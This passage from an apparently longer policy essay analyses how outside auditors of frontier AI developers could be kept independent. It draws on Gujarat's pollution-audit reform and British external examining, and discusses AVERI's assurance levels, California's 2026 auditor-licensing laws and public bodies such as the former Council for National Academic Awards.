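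Gujarat's auditors were inventing numbers. Nothing comparable has been found among AI evaluators, who are more likely to soften their wording or decide not to press an objection. A reform that cuts crude fraud by 80% might do much less to reduce these faults. The improvement would also be harder to measure, because nobody can return two weeks later and remeasure how an evaluator weighed the evidence.

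Some AI evaluations do produce readings of that kind. A second team can rerun a sample of an evaluator's capability tests on the same model with the same settings, which is close to what the engineering colleges did. But paying for accuracy could do harm when the evaluator's conclusion is about risk. Suppose an evaluator believes a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous but expects the re-checker to say 10%. If pay depends on agreement, the evaluator earns more by reporting a figure near 10%. The scheme would reward evaluators for predicting the prevailing opinion, even when it is wrong.

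Planting flaws could provide the missing measurement. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes the thing under inspection and checks whether the inspector reports the change. Duflo and colleagues thought re-checks were a good substitute, because pollution varies without anyone secretly changing it. Rahman's idea may be more practical in AI, since an organiser can train a hidden flaw into a model and pay a bonus to evaluators who find it, with a deduction for false alarms.

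The small number of evaluators is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year, all certified for the same task. AI evaluators specialise, so a lottery that sent a biosecurity group to investigate scheming would waste everyone's time, and a lottery among the two or three groups that do study scheming would barely be a lottery. Random re-checks also deter cheating less when each evaluator does little work. At a 20% rate, someone who invents 15 readings has a 96% chance that at least one will be re-checked:

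1 − 0.8¹⁵ = 96%

If a regulator re-checked a random 20% of assessments, an evaluator that completes two a year would have only a 36% chance of a re-check in a given year (1 − 0.8²). The regulator would need to re-check most assessments, or rerun a sample of the tests in every one.

Developers would also object to giving people they hadn't chosen access to their most secret work. As a compromise, they could be allowed to reject one candidate, but they would have to give a reason, such as a security risk or a conflict of interest, and someone else would have to judge it. Otherwise they could use the veto to remove the harshest candidate. In the earlier example of five historians, a random choice gave an average mark of 60, and letting the department pick the more lenient of two raised it to 63. If the appointing body instead draws three names, the department strikes out the harshest and a lottery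 decides between the other two, the expected mark is 62.25, so the veto brings back three quarters of the bias.

There appears to be no detailed proposal for assigning auditors to AI developers. The closest ideas concern who would pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues list payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and payment by business customers, and recommend research rather than choosing one. They note that even a small levy could support many more auditors. A 0.1% levy on $13 billion in revenue, for example, would raise $13 million, the amount that AVERI, Brundage's organisation, hoped to raise for a staff of 14.

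The paper says payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. That argument is good for ordinary losses but weaker for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer, which has little reason to price damage it could never pay for. The idea may also appeal to AVERI's supporters. The Decoder names the AI Underwriting Company among AVERI's funders, and two of the paper's authors work there.

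The Gujarat reform stops companies from shopping for an auditor by assigning one to them. Paying auditors from a common pool without assigning them would leave companies free to shop. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this, but a company can offer every candidate the same terms and still choose the most lenient auditor.

### A professional or licensing body sets the standard

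The examined body can keep choosing its examiner if someone else decides what the examiner must look for. British professional bodies already do this when they accredit courses that lead to a professional qualification, and some appoint examiners themselves. Universities can't easily ignore them, because a course that loses accreditation may no longer qualify its graduates for the profession.

People in the sector told the Higher Education Academy that standards were more consistent in subjects with a professional regulator. That is plausible for the pass threshold, because regulators care most about keeping out incompetent people, but it doesn't seem to extend to finer judgements. Nursing was one of four subjects in the 2015 marking experiment, in which six examiners per subject each marked the same five pieces of work. All six agreed on only one of the 20 pieces, so the nursing examiners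 must have disagreed about at least four of their five.

AI evaluators have the beginnings of a professional body. In December 2025, METR, Transluce, AVERI, SecureBio and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards, and the forum has published its first. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes AVERI as a think tank, rather than an audit firm, that is trying to work out how to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal".

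AVERI's main proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors look mainly at particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 2 they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At Level 4 an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

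The scale would help readers distinguish between reports that now sound alike. A verdict of "low risk" after six weeks with selected documents would carry a different label from the same verdict after unrestricted access. But the levels grade the audit rather than the model. A Level 2 audit could establish very reliably that a company had followed a weak safety framework, much as an examiner can confirm that University A applied its own criteria. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to judge companies against industry best practice, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

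They also propose accrediting auditors, with a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Their model is the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. The best argument for this arrangement is that an auditor who might lose the right to work anywhere has a reason to resist pressure from any single client.

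On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills that put part of this into law. Under SB 813, a state agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk. It must also set procedures for suspending or removing them. Under AB 1405, the same agency must open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out covered audits.

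SB 813 is much weaker than its sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, first intended. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan in which companies could volunteer for certification in exchange for some protection from legal liability. In a later version, which the California State Assembly analysed, a public commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and a stricter one for safety. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), includes neither the commission nor the protection. It lets a court treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive, and it doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

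The auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, provided the fee is at market rates and does not depend on the result. Gujarat's auditors had a similar financial tie to the plants. AB 1405 forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company during an audit, and an earlier draft would have extended the ban for 12 months afterwards (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so the audits California will regulate are mostly about process standards.

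The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California would be creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The objection has some force, because a licence based on immature standards can make poor audits look official, and each state may license different things. But standards also develop through use, and the California agency must revise its criteria as better practice emerges. OpenAI supported both bills, which was easier because neither required it to hire an auditor.

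Virginia is at an earlier stage. An April law, which Fathom (2026) welcomed, orders a state commission to study verification organisations, and Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). A state that both required audits and licensed auditors would have a fuller system than Illinois, which for now will do only the first, or California, which will do only the second.

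### A central public body approves or inspects

British higher education once had a public body with the power that external examiners lack. The Council for National Academic Awards, founded in 1964, was responsible for degrees at the polytechnics and other colleges outside the university sector. The degrees legally belonged to the Council, so a college couldn't award one on its own authority.

Brown's *Comparability of degree standards* explains how the Council judged a course. A college submitted its plans, and a panel of subject specialists visited to check whether the curriculum was sound and the proposed standard suited the award. The panels included academics from the existing universities, which gave the Council an outside standard for comparison. In 1965 the Council promised to impose only the requirements needed to keep its degrees comparable with those of universities. It later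 moved from approving individual courses to accrediting whole institutions.

The Council could refuse a weak course before any student enrolled, and it saw plans from colleges all over the country. The Lindop Report of 1985 held that outside approval, backed by external examining, could help to keep every college's degrees above a minimum standard. Approving a plan doesn't show what students will achieve, so the Council also needed external examiners. Its panels relied on the same tacit judgement as other academics, and no study appears to have tested whether its degrees matched the universities' in standard.

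The government abolished the Council in 1992, after deciding to let polytechnics become universities. Within two years the education secretary, John Patten, asked the Council's successor to pay more attention to comparable standards. On a visit to Malaysia and Singapore, he had heard many complaints about British universities' commercial ventures there and wondered whether the change had compromised standards. His worry suggests that ministers found it easier to remove a central check than to replace it, though it doesn't prove that standards had fallen.

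Government AI institutes are public bodies that test models, often before release, but they lack the Council's power because developers don't need their approval. The European Commission's powers are closer to the Council's. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But these powers apply to models already on the market, whereas the Council gave its approval beforehand.

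Public funding would free evaluators from depending on developers or donors, and a public body with legal powers could evaluate models without a developer's invitation. But Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments, which may lack the expertise, capacity and agility. In January 2026 the UK's AISI had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The American institute, CAISI, had far less, although most leading developers are in the United States. Nonprofits and government institutes together probably had only a few hundred specialist evaluators.

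A new AI regulator couldn't recruit as the Council did, by borrowing academics from universities that it didn't oversee and whose standards the public already accepted. No established group of safe developers exists to lend it experts, and engineers from one company would be examining a competitor's secrets. California gives such engineers a limited role in the working groups that advise on its criteria. These groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, but members will discuss general standards without seeing each other's models.

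A regulator with few staff might follow the Council's later practice and approve a developer's whole system of testing and safeguards instead of each model. That would avoid delaying every update, and it would cover models that the developer uses internally and never releases. But an approved developer can still produce a dangerous model, so the regulator would have to keep the right to inspect any model at times the developer couldn't predict, as the engineering colleges inspected the factories in Gujarat.
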